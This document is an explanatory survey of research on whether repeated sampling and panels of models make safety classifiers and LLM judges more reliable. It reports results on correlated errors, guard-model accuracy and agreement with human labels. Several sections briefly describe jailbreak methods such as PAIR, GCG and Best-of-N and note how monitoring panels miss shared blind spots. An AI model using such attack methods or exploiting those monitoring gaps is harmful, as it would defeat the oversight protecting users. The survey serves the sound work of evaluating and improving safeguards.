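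A steady score doesn't guarantee steady verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A standard deviation of 0.0074 on 1,400 prompts would result if the verdicts on about 30% of the prompts were coin flips. The true share is probably much lower, since most of the systems ran at temperature 0, but a team would still have to compare verdicts on each prompt to know whether voting could help.

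The benchmark also shows errors that voting is unlikely to fix. Over the five runs, Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's guard model, caught 70% of the harmful prompts overall but only 42% of the hate speech. A gap that wide suggests a consistent weakness, so an operator who needs to catch hate speech would probably need a different model or more training data.

Guard models that reason in writing before giving a verdict can vary more between runs, since each run can follow a different line of reasoning. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained several such models at NVIDIA and sampled each test item four times at temperature 0.6. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of harmful items caught) into one number between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of F1 between runs was only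 0.002 to 0.004 on standard safety benchmarks, but it reached 0.022 for one model on a benchmark with unfamiliar safety policies.

Sreedhar and colleagues also give one of the few item-level counts for harm labels. They ran a trained guard four times on each item in a large training set. It was right all four times on 85% of the items, so voting could not have improved those verdicts. On the other 15%, the guard was wrong at least once, and it may have misjudged some of these items every time. The share with mixed verdicts could be larger on new text, because these items came from the kind of data the guard had learned from.

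The researchers used the mixed verdicts for training instead of voting. They treated items with two or three correct verdicts out of four as close to the model's decision boundary, added extra copies of them to the training data and trained the model again. This improved performance by only about 0.5%, but it added no computation to each later judgment, whereas a vote of four would have quadrupled it.

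### A vote-count test on deceptive proposals

A study of financial fraud gives a clearer test of voting, because the researchers varied the number of model votes and compared the results with human labels. The study examines decentralised autonomous organisations, online groups whose members vote on proposals that software then carries out on a blockchain. Each proposal has a plain-language description and code. Most voters read only the description, so an attacker can describe a routine payment and submit code that does something else. In one case, members of the Pepe Cash organisation approved what looked like a transfer to a marketing wallet, but the code sent the tokens to an address the proposer controlled.

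*Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for such proposals. The detector first simulates the code and lists its actions. A language model then looks for a passage in the description that justifies each action, and the detector flags proposals with unsupported actions. The researchers tested it with one, three, five and seven passes on 144 proposals that people had labelled. The table includes counts calculated from the published rates, which imply that 88 of the proposals were deceptive or otherwise mismatched.

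| Passes | Mismatches caught, of 88 | Recall | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Cost per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 93.2% | 32 | 71.9% | 0.812 | $0.016 |
| 3 | 86 | 97.7% | 30 | 74.1% | 0.843 | $0.048 |
| 5 | 86 | 97.7% | 31 | 73.5% | 0.839 | $0.080 |
| 7 | 86 | 97.7% | 32 | 72.9% | 0.835 | $0.112 |

Three passes caught four more mismatches than one pass did. Further passes caught no more, and each cost another $0.016. The passes can run in parallel, so a verdict takes about nine seconds regardless of the number of passes. Cai and colleagues chose five passes for the deployed system to leave a margin for stability.

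Voting removed four of the six misses but hardly any of the false alarms. On a larger set of labelled proposals, false alarms came mostly from honest proposals whose descriptions left out details of what the code would do. Those details are missing in every pass, so the model tends to flag the proposal each time. The misses that voting corrected were borderline cases, which a single pass might or might not flag.

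Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than adding votes. GPT-4o caught 46.6% of the mismatches when asked whether the code did anything malicious or hidden, and 83.0% when asked to find supporting text for each action. Someone with a limited budget would do better to improve the prompt before considering a second or third vote.

The published prompt also tells the model to reason independently five times within one reply and report the most frequent result, which takes less compute than drawing separate samples. Unlike separate samples, these attempts are not independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. The later attempts may simply repeat the first conclusion.

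The task is similar but not identical to harm classification. The detector compares a description with a list of actions, so there is usually a factual answer, while a harm label often depends on the threshold a policy sets. More than half of the test proposals were mismatches, a much larger share than harmful messages make up in ordinary chatbot traffic. The improvement in recall is based on four proposals, so its exact size is uncertain.

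### Repeated sampling on radiology questions

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with human labels. It used 200 text-only multiple-choice questions about radiology. Before the researchers ran any model, a radiologist marked which answer options could lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them. The researchers could then count high-risk errors separately from harmless mistakes.

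The researchers tested eight models, comparing each model's single answer at temperature 0 with a majority vote over 20 of its samples at temperature 0.7. Two of the models were expensive to run, so the researchers drew only three or five samples from them. The models answered in three conditions, seeing the question alone, with a correct explanation that also contained a distracting sentence, or with passages retrieved from Radiopaedia, an online reference work. The researchers also recorded how often the individual samples were right.

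| Information given | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, average sample | Accuracy, majority vote | High-risk errors, single answer | High-risk errors, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 79.3% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with a distraction | 94.5% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Retrieved passages | 80.8% | 80.4% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% |

No figure changed by more than one percentage point. With the question alone, the majority vote was 0.2 points more accurate than the average sample. A majority vote of 20 independent samples with the same average accuracy would have been almost perfect, so the models must have made mostly the same mistakes from sample to sample.

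Better information removed many of those mistakes. Across all 34 models in the study, a radiologist's short explanation of the correct answer raised accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. Wind and colleagues point out that these gains are an upper limit, because the radiologist knew the right answer when writing the explanation. But they suggest that the errors came largely from missing or misapplied knowledge, which further samples from the same model cannot correct.

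A second radiologist independently labelled all the options and agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. The second radiologist used a broader definition of risk, so the absolute error rates depend on whose labels the study uses. The accuracy comparison is unaffected because it uses each question's answer key, not the risk labels.

### Three-model votes on the same questions

Wind and colleagues also tried majority votes among three different models. They chose four panels in advance: three mid-sized models from different developers, three large models from different developers, three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, and a mixture of sizes and developers. All four did better than the average of the 34 models, partly because their members were stronger than average. But on average the panels were slightly less accurate than their own best member and made slightly more high-risk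 errors. This comparison slightly favours the single model, because the researchers used results on the same questions to pick the best member.

All three members of a panel often gave the same wrong answer. When given only the question, they did so on an average of 5.9% of the questions. If three models each got 20% of questions wrong independently, all three would be wrong on only 0.8%, and they would not always choose the same wrong option. When given retrieved passages as well, the panel of large models got 26 of the 200 questions wrong, and on 18 of those all three members gave the same wrong answer. Every model received the same passages, so a misleading passage could have misled all three.

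On 15 of the 200 questions, more than half of the 34 models chose a high-risk option when shown only the question. On one question, all 34 were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option. The models came from several developers and ranged from under one billion to 685 billion parameters, so differences in size and origin did not prevent these shared errors.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement among samples might show which verdicts to doubt even when voting doesn't improve them, and some evaluators already use it this way. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, samples its judge three times, requires two matching verdicts and marks the case for human review unless all three agree.

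In the radiology study, Wind and colleagues tested how well agreement between samples separates right answers from high-risk wrong ones. They gave each set of samples a confidence score, which is 1 when all samples agree and falls as they spread over more answers. On a four-option question with 20 samples, 19 matching answers give a score of 0.88, and 18 give at most just under 0.80. When the models received only the question, the average score was 0.95 for right answers and 0.88 for high-risk wrong ones. When they also received a report from an automated multi-step search, the averages were 0.97 and 0.93.

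Disagreement was therefore a little more common on high-risk errors, but most of those errors were still consistent. With the question alone, high-risk errors made up 12.0% of all answers, and those that scored at least 0.80 made up 8.0%. An operator who checked only answers below 0.80 would have missed roughly two thirds of the high-risk errors.

Studies of other subjects also found that a model's samples can agree on a wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes an experiment by Tan and colleagues that tested whether disagreement between samples could reveal errors. When a model's wrong answers varied between samples, the detector scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When all 15 samples gave the same wrong answer, it scored 0.46. In another study that Althoubi describes, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science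 questions on which more than 80% of its samples agreed, although the researcher had not recorded the exact model versions.

Althoubi's own experiment tested whether written reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. It used two Qwen 3 models that can answer with or without reasoning, so each mode used the same trained model. Each model answered every problem eight times. On a set of four-option science questions, two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question from the smaller model matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons across models and benchmarks. It also made the models wrong less often. On the main mathematics benchmark, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting captured a similar share of the possible improvement in both modes.

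Two wrong yes-or-no labels on the same item always match, so agreement between samples is less informative for a harm label than for a mathematics problem. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) reports results for small models on tasks with many possible answers. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting made results worse, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes, so a low count was a useful warning. A vote between two labels can't give this warning, because the winner of five votes always has at least three.

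A more selective approach is to use a few samples to decide when to trust the vote. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two such signals that take little compute on hard science problems, where small models often did worse with 64 votes than with one. Neither signal could prevent this drop in accuracy. Althoubi gave more weight to samples that appeared more confident. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark did reliably better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and majority votes almost always gave the same answer, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56% of the time.

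A split vote is therefore a useful but incomplete warning for safety judgments. If a guard model is equally likely to call a message harmful or harmless, five samples will disagree about 94% of the time, and the message is worth a closer look. If the model wrongly calls a harmful message harmless in 95% of samples, all five will agree on the wrong verdict 77% of the time. Checking for disagreement identifies borderline items, where voting can also correct occasional errors, but misses most items the model consistently gets wrong.

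An any-flag rule, which blocks a message if any sample flags it, would make use of the rare correct verdicts. With five samples, it would block a harmful message that the guard flags 30% of the time in 83% of cases, whereas a majority vote would block it in 16%. But it would also block 23% of harmless messages that have a 5% chance of a false alarm per sample. These experiments used majority votes or averages, so they do not show whether guard models produce enough rare correct verdicts to justify the extra false alarms.

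## Experiments that combine different models

The models in the three-model radiology panels often made the same mistakes. Other researchers have measured how much the errors of different models overlap, though mostly on tasks other than safety.

### Nine judges from seven developers

Kohli assembled a panel of nine models: two from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The models' main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In AlphaNLI, the judge instead picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority label counted as correct.

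On MNLI, the main dataset, the average error correlation between two judges was 0.391. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Panels of five were already equivalent to 1.96 on average, and a panel of unlimited size with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The table also includes RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot replies.

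| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best member | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and they were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

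The last column comes from a simulation. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the 100 people had disagreed, then counted how often each judge gave each label in each group. For each item, the simulation drew every judge's vote independently at random from those frequencies and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times. The simulated judges therefore make errors as often as the real ones, but within a group their errors do not tend to fall on the same items. On MNLI, their majority vote would be right 94.0% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel's.

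Better engineering might not recover all of those 22 points, because the simulation spreads each judge's errors evenly over the items in a group, while real items in the same group differ in how much they confuse models. An item that misleads all nine real judges therefore misleads each simulated judge only some of the time. But ambiguous items are not the main cause of the overlap. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

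Kohli also tried to close the gap with better weighting. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the judges' pattern of agreement, without using the correct labels. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 10.5% of the gap, but made the panel worse on MNLI. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items changed almost nothing. A method that gives less weight to judges with overlapping errors closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

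Weighting the judges could help little because they had similar accuracy, from 64.4% to 71.8% on MNLI, so weights based on accuracy were almost equal. Weighting also cannot help on items that every judge gets wrong, and there were 51 of these in MNLI.

Choosing judges from different developers only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. A panel with only the most accurate judge from each developer was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the full panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges instead would also have raised it.

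People's errors overlapped less than the models' errors did. Ten labels drawn at random from the 100 human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, depending on the dataset. Item difficulty therefore does not fully explain why the models agreed so often when they were wrong.

None of these tasks is harm classification, for which developers often train specialized guard models. These models might share more or fewer errors than Kohli's judges, so an operator can reuse the method but not the figure of 2.18.

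### Shared errors across hundreds of models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared errors in more than 350 models. They used published answers from two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

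When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some pairs gave the same wrong answer almost every time. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A panel can therefore include near copies of the same model even if their names and developers differ.

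Kim and colleagues then estimated how this agreement depends on the two models' characteristics. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On the smaller one, a shared developer added 2.2 points, and architecture information was not consistently available.

More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. They estimated that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 5 points more often than two average models on the larger leaderboard, and about 13 points more often on the smaller one. One possible reason is that the questions more accurate models still get wrong have an especially tempting wrong answer.

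These percentages do not apply to yes-or-no harm labels, because two models that both get such a label wrong must have given the same answer. The relevant measure for those labels is the error correlation in Kohli's study.

Shared errors also bias judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, this judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own developer. In safety testing, a judge might similarly pass a harmful reply because it has the same blind spot as the model that wrote it.

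### Beating the average member or the best one

An earlier study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), found more favourable results for panels. It compared a panel of smaller models from different families with a single large judge, at a time when most evaluators used GPT-4 alone. Across six datasets, the panel did better, cost less than a seventh as much and showed less of the bias that a single model brings to its judgments.

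This result is compatible with Kohli's, because a panel can beat an outside judge, or the average of its own members, and still do no better than its best member. On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, which is 4.5 points better than the average but only 0.2 points better than its best member.

The choice between a panel and a single model depends on whether the operator has labelled examples. Without them, the operator can't tell which of the nine models is best for a task, and might pick the one that was right only 64.4% of the time. A panel removes that risk. With enough labelled examples, the operator can identify a strong model and run it alone, with a ninth as many calls. That choice needs to be rechecked for each new task, because the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI.

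### Ensembles of safety classifiers

A fair test of a safety ensemble compares it with its best member at the same false-alarm rate, but most published comparisons report F1 scores instead.

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) combined three small neural networks that detect jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions). They chose networks with different strengths. One (v3) raises few false alarms, and another (v9) catches more jailbreaks. The third sorts prompts into 15 classes, but the ensemble uses only its probability that a prompt is harmless. GuardNet averages the three scores and flags a prompt if the average is above a threshold.

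On 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark that the networks had not seen in training, GuardNet had an F1 of 0.714 and v3 had 0.667. Neither score is good, because the published rates imply that half the prompts were harmful, and a detector that flagged everything in such a set would score 0.667. GuardNet flagged 85% of the harmful prompts and 53% of the harmless ones.

AUROC gives better evidence for the ensemble. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not depend on a threshold, and random scoring would give 0.5. GuardNet's AUROC was 0.747 and v3's was 0.650. This suggests that the ensemble catches more attacks than v3 at many false-alarm rates, though it does not show how many more at the low rates that a deployed system needs. With about 100 prompts of each kind, each AUROC has a standard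 error of nearly 0.04. Neves and colleagues give benchmark results for only one of the ensemble's three members, which may not be the best one.

On a private test of 50 prompts, GuardNet's F1 was 0.92 and v3's was 0.87, a difference of two errors, at thresholds chosen on the same 50 prompts. The ensemble's practical advantage may be its speed, since GuardNet needs only about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Llama 3.1 8B, a single model about 170 times larger, separated the benchmark prompts better, with an AUROC of 0.864.

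*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tested combinations of larger models at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. Of the 929 prompts, 770 were harmless ones from public service chatbots, including some forceful instructions that resemble attacks. The other 159 were attacks generated by an automated system. Five models each scored every prompt from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For each combination of models, the researchers chose the weights and threshold that gave the highest F1 on four fifths of the prompts, then tested them on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until every fifth had served as the test set.

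| Models combined | Best combination | F1 | Combinations that beat their strongest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1 | 0.880 | – |
| 2 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | 0.896 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.901 | 2 of 10 |
| 4 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.899 | 0 of 5 |

The best combination of three models made about seven fewer errors on the 929 prompts than the best single model. This probably overstates the improvement slightly, because the researchers tested 25 combinations and the best one likely had some luck. Testing the weights on separate prompts does not correct for this.

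The scores also do not show whether the combination would perform better at an equal false-alarm rate. At the default threshold, GPT-5.1 caught 125 of the 159 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of the 770 harmless prompts. Gemini 3 Flash caught 146 attacks but wrongly flagged 37 harmless prompts. A combination with a higher F1 than either model could have almost any balance between misses and false alarms. GovTech uses a single faster model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, for its live service.

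Weights chosen in advance can become outdated when traffic changes. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and Galinkin (2024) proposed adjusting the weights during deployment. They trained several safety classifiers, which they called experts, on a new dataset of about 26,000 human-labeled exchanges covering 13 main categories of risk and 9 rarer ones. They then combined the experts using a no-regret algorithm, which shifts weight toward the experts that turn out to be right.

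A "no-regret" algorithm is mathematically guaranteed, over a long enough period, to have an average loss almost as low as that of the best single expert in the ensemble, even if the operator does not know in advance which expert that is. The ensemble is not guaranteed to do better than that expert. The algorithm also needs continuing feedback about which verdicts were right. Because the guarantee covers total loss, it limits false alarms only to the extent that the operator's definition of loss penalises them.

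### Majority and unanimity rules in practice

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured majority votes on harm labels directly. Five chat models answered 5,000 prompts, of which 30% were harmless and the rest malicious, complex or borderline. Panels of three small judges then labelled each reply, and a reply counted as harmful if at least two judges flagged it. The researchers compared all 20 possible mixed panels from a pool of six judges with a vote among three copies of Llama 3.1 8B and with Llama Guard 3 alone.

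Each cell in the table gives precision, recall and the false-alarm rate, in that order. The figures for mixed panels are medians over the 20 panels.

| Source of replies | Mixed panels | Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 52.5%, 43.6%, 3.5% | 43.6%, 49.6%, 5.4% | 29.5%, 31.6%, 6.8% |
| GLM-4-32B | 28.7%, 41.4%, 4.7% | 23.6%, 51.4%, 6.4% | 15.3%, 26.7%, 6.4% |
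| phi-4 | 8.6%, 21.6%, 2.9% | 8.9%, 30.6%, 3.2% | 3.5%, 23.2%, 7.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.1%, 49.5%, 10.8% | 32.8%, 37.9%, 4.8% | 30.6%, 36.0%, 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0%, 68.2%, 12.9% | 34.0%, 36.6%, 4.8% | 57.6%, 13.2%, 0.6% |

In all five rows, whichever vote caught more harmful replies also raised more false alarms. Compared with repeated votes from one model, the mixed panels flagged fewer replies from the GLM models and phi-4, and more from the two Qwen models. Changing the threshold could have had a similar effect, so the results do not show that mixing models is better than repeating one at the same false-alarm rate. On the GLM replies, both kinds of vote did clearly better than Llama Guard 3, catching more harmful replies without raising more false alarms.

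One example shows how a mixed panel can help. Phi-4 wrote a story in which a girl fights a sexist boy and others laugh as he cries. The story's reference label was "harmful", but all three copies of Llama classified it as harmless. In a mixed panel, Llama did so again, but Qwen3 and Gemma classified the story as harmful and outvoted it. Whether such a story should count as harmful is a policy question.

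The reference labels came from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, so these rates measure agreement with that model. To check the labels, Chen, Cai and colleagues had a different large model label 100 of the replies, and its labels matched Qwen3-235B's on 99. But Qwen3-235B had marked only nine of those as harmful, too few to test its harm labels well.

*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) compared automatic labels for generated video with the human consensus. When arguable clips counted as harmful, a panel of automatic labellers had a precision of 93.8% and a recall of 91.2%. A single automatic labeller had a precision of 96.1% and a recall of 82.8%. For every 1,000 harmful clips, the panel would therefore catch 84 more than the single labeller and wrongly flag about 27 more.

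*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested a majority rule and a unanimity rule for fact-checking. Three small models accepted or rejected factual claims without looking anything up. Half the claims were true, and the other half contained a wrong number or name. A claim needed two acceptances to pass under the majority rule and three under the unanimity rule. The unanimity rule was therefore an any-flag rule, since one rejection was enough to reject a claim.

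| Type of error in the false claims | Rule for accepting | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | majority | 57.3% | 41.9% |
| Wrong number | unanimity | 79.9% | 72.7% |
| Wrong name | majority | 88.1% | 36.1% |
| Wrong name | unanimity | 96.5% | 60.6% |

Requiring unanimity caught more false claims, but it rejected even more true ones. For wrong names, it caught 8.4 percentage points more of the false claims and rejected 24.5 points more of the true ones. The rule would be unusable in a moderation system if it flagged harmless messages at a similar rate, because most messages are harmless. However, a dedicated safety classifier should raise far fewer false alarms than these judges.

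### Choosing members that make different mistakes

Turkmen and colleagues choose panel members by how much new information each one adds, to make the panel's errors overlap less. Their method starts with a labelled set of yes-or-no items that every candidate model has already judged. It first selects the model whose verdicts most reduce uncertainty about the correct label. It then repeatedly adds the model that most reduces the remaining uncertainty, until the panel is as large as the operator's budget allows.

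The quantity it maximises is called conditional mutual information. If errors are equally likely for both labels, it equals

*I*(*Y*; *X*) − *I*(*X*; *X*ₛ) + *I*(*E*; *E*ₛ).

In the formula, *Y* is the correct label, *X* is the candidate's verdict and *X*ₛ is the set of verdicts from the models already on the panel. *E* records whether *X* is wrong, and *E*ₛ records which verdicts in *X*ₛ are wrong. *I*(*A*; *B*) is how much information *A* gives about *B*. A candidate scores higher for accuracy, through *I*(*Y*; *X*), and lower for repeating the panel's verdicts, through *I*(*X*; *X*ₛ).

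The term *I*(*E*; *E*ₛ) rewards any regular relationship between errors, including a tendency to be wrong on different items. For example, if two detectors are never wrong together, any verdict they agree on must be right. A method without this term can overemphasise difference. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so penalising all agreement favours weak models.

Turkmen and colleagues tested the method with 12 models on 8,366 true-or-false items made from medical exam questions. The five most accurate models had a combined error rate of 17.0%, compared with 16.3% for the five that the method selected. The four most accurate models were all from OpenAI, while the method chose two from OpenAI and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. A selection rule without the error term chose Llama 3.1 8B second, although that model was right only 66% of the time. The error rate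 of the panels chosen by this rule levelled off at about 17.3%.

The improvement over the best single model was small. In one run, GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of 16.9%, and using five well-chosen models instead removed only about 4% of those errors. Larger panels did worse. The method gives each case the label that was more common for its exact pattern of verdicts in the labelled data. Twelve yes-or-no verdicts can form 4,096 patterns, and most of these were rare or absent among the roughly 6,700 labelled items available.

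Half of these items were true and half were false, but harmful messages are rare in real traffic. Minimising the total error rate there would therefore favour models that flag almost nothing. A better method would be to set a limit on false alarms for the whole panel, then add the candidate that catches the most harmful items the current panel misses.

The best model to add to an ensemble need not be the most accurate one. In Le and colleagues' experiment, adding Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini raised F1 from 0.896 to 0.899, while adding the more accurate Gemini 3 Flash lowered it to 0.889. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they fit the theory that a new model's value depends on what the others already catch.

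Developers can also build ensemble members to differ. The German moderation ensemble in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* takes nine votes from three groups of voters, one of which never votes for the most common class. The other two groups have enough votes to win when they agree on that class, so the restricted group can change the outcome only when they are split. Anthropic also combines members that work in different ways, a text classifier and a probe that reads the chat model's internal activations.

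Guard models can disagree because they define harm differently, so frequent disagreement does not prove that they correct each other's mistakes. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had an agreement score of 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama Guard scored only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Its categories come from Meta's usage policy and give heavy weight to privacy and intellectual property, so some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as harmful. Adding Llama Guard under an any-flag rule would block more kinds of content, which the operator may or may not want.

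### When agreement calls for outside evidence

Looking for disagreement misses errors that a whole panel shares, just as it misses errors that one model repeats in every sample. In Zhou and Lin's experiment, all three judges accepted the same 20.1% of the claims with wrong numbers, so checking only disputed claims missed these errors.

Zhou and Lin propose testing the panel in advance on a set of claims known to be false. They treat the panel's agreement as unreliable if three conditions hold. The average correlation between the judges' misses must be above 0.15. All three judges must miss the same claim more than 1.5 times as often as independent judges would. This must also be unlikely to be chance, which the researchers test by shuffling each judge's misses among the claims 3,000 times. If a panel meets all three conditions, the same judges re-examine every claim they accepted, this time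 with a trusted reference, while the claims they rejected stay rejected.

The panel met the conditions in every trial on wrong numbers and wrong names. Among false claims that GPT-4o could identify, all three judges accepted 15.9% of those with wrong numbers, 3.1 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. All three accepted only 3.1% of those with wrong names, but this was 18 times the expected rate. Checking accepted claims against references reduced the share of false claims accepted from 42.7% to zero for numbers and from 11.9% to zero for names. The share of true claims accepted stayed the same, at about 58% for numbers and 64% for names.

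Those references directly contradicted the false claims, which is the best case. In a harder test, the judges assessed scientific claims using poor evidence, which consisted of sentences found by a simple keyword search. The share of false claims they accepted fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of true claims they accepted also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%.

Three larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the panel of smaller models. When the larger models checked the claims they had accepted against the full abstracts of the relevant papers, a majority still accepted only 2 of the 190.

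An operator applying the thresholds should consider how often joint misses occur as well as how far they exceed the rate independence would predict. In a set of claims with other altered details, unanimous misses were 55 times as common as independence would predict, but they made up only 0.3% of the claims, or about one claim in the whole set. The operator also has to repeat the test when the traffic changes. One panel passed the test on one kind of false claim, but later accepted 42.9% of the false claims when the researchers replaced them all with claims containing wrong numbers.

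This procedure would be harder to apply to moderation. A reference work can settle whether a chemical is dangerous, but not whether a message is a threat or a joke, so a human reviewer may be the only available check. Checking everything that passes would also mean checking almost all traffic a second time, because a moderation system passes nearly all messages, whereas the panel in the fact-checking experiment accepted about half the claims or fewer. An operator whose panel shows many joint misses could instead check a random sample of the messages the panel passes, along with every message on the topics where those misses are concentrated.

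## Comparisons with human labels

Votes among models converge on the answer the models give most often. Researchers compare that answer with human labels to check whether it is right. The results depend heavily on which texts people label, and people disagree about how to label some texts.

### Judges on replies to attacks

Some comparisons with human labels are encouraging. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), three general-purpose models voted on whether replies were harmful. In a check of 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies in each language studied, the majority label matched the human one about 94% of the time. That figure is for the vote alone, so it does not show whether a single judge would have done as well.

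*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for replies to attacks. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five methods. The simplest method repeats the request unchanged. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request. GCG adds a string of characters found by an automated search, and its variant GCG-REINFORCE guides the search with a judge's scores. Best-of-N randomly changes characters in the request and tries again, up to 10,000 times.

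People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Raters assessed whether the model had complied, so a reply that gave dangerous instructions counted as harmful even if the instructions would not work. By this standard, 1,437 replies (22%) were harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labels from hired raters and agreed with 95% of them.

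The study compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: HarmBench's own classifier, Llama Guard 3, JailJudge and Aegis Guard. The main test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies from each pairing of model and attack, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful would not have helped much. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

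The researchers blame differences between the texts that developers use to validate judges and the texts that attacks produce. Attacks can make a model express harmful content in garbled or unusual language. Models also differ in style, so a judge validated on one model's replies may misclassify another's. Subject matter also makes a difference, since subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence.

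These effects interact, so a judge's accuracy on one combination of model and attack is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. For plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B.

### The effect of labelling only flagged replies

The study's main limitation is that people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had scored as harmful. Most attack attempts end in an obvious refusal, and labelling them all would have used up the budget. But this selection removed most of the easy cases, on which judges are usually right. For example, if StrongREJECT flagged 100 replies out of 1,000, a second judge that was right on 57 of those and on 99% of the other 900 would be 57% accurate on the flagged replies but about 95% accurate overall.

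The selection also affects which errors the study can find. StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless reply in the set, so other judges were more likely to misclassify these replies than average harmless ones. The set excludes harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, so the study cannot show how often the four judges would have caught them. The near-chance accuracy it reports therefore applies to replies that a judge has already flagged as harmful, not to everything an attack produces, and even less to ordinary traffic.

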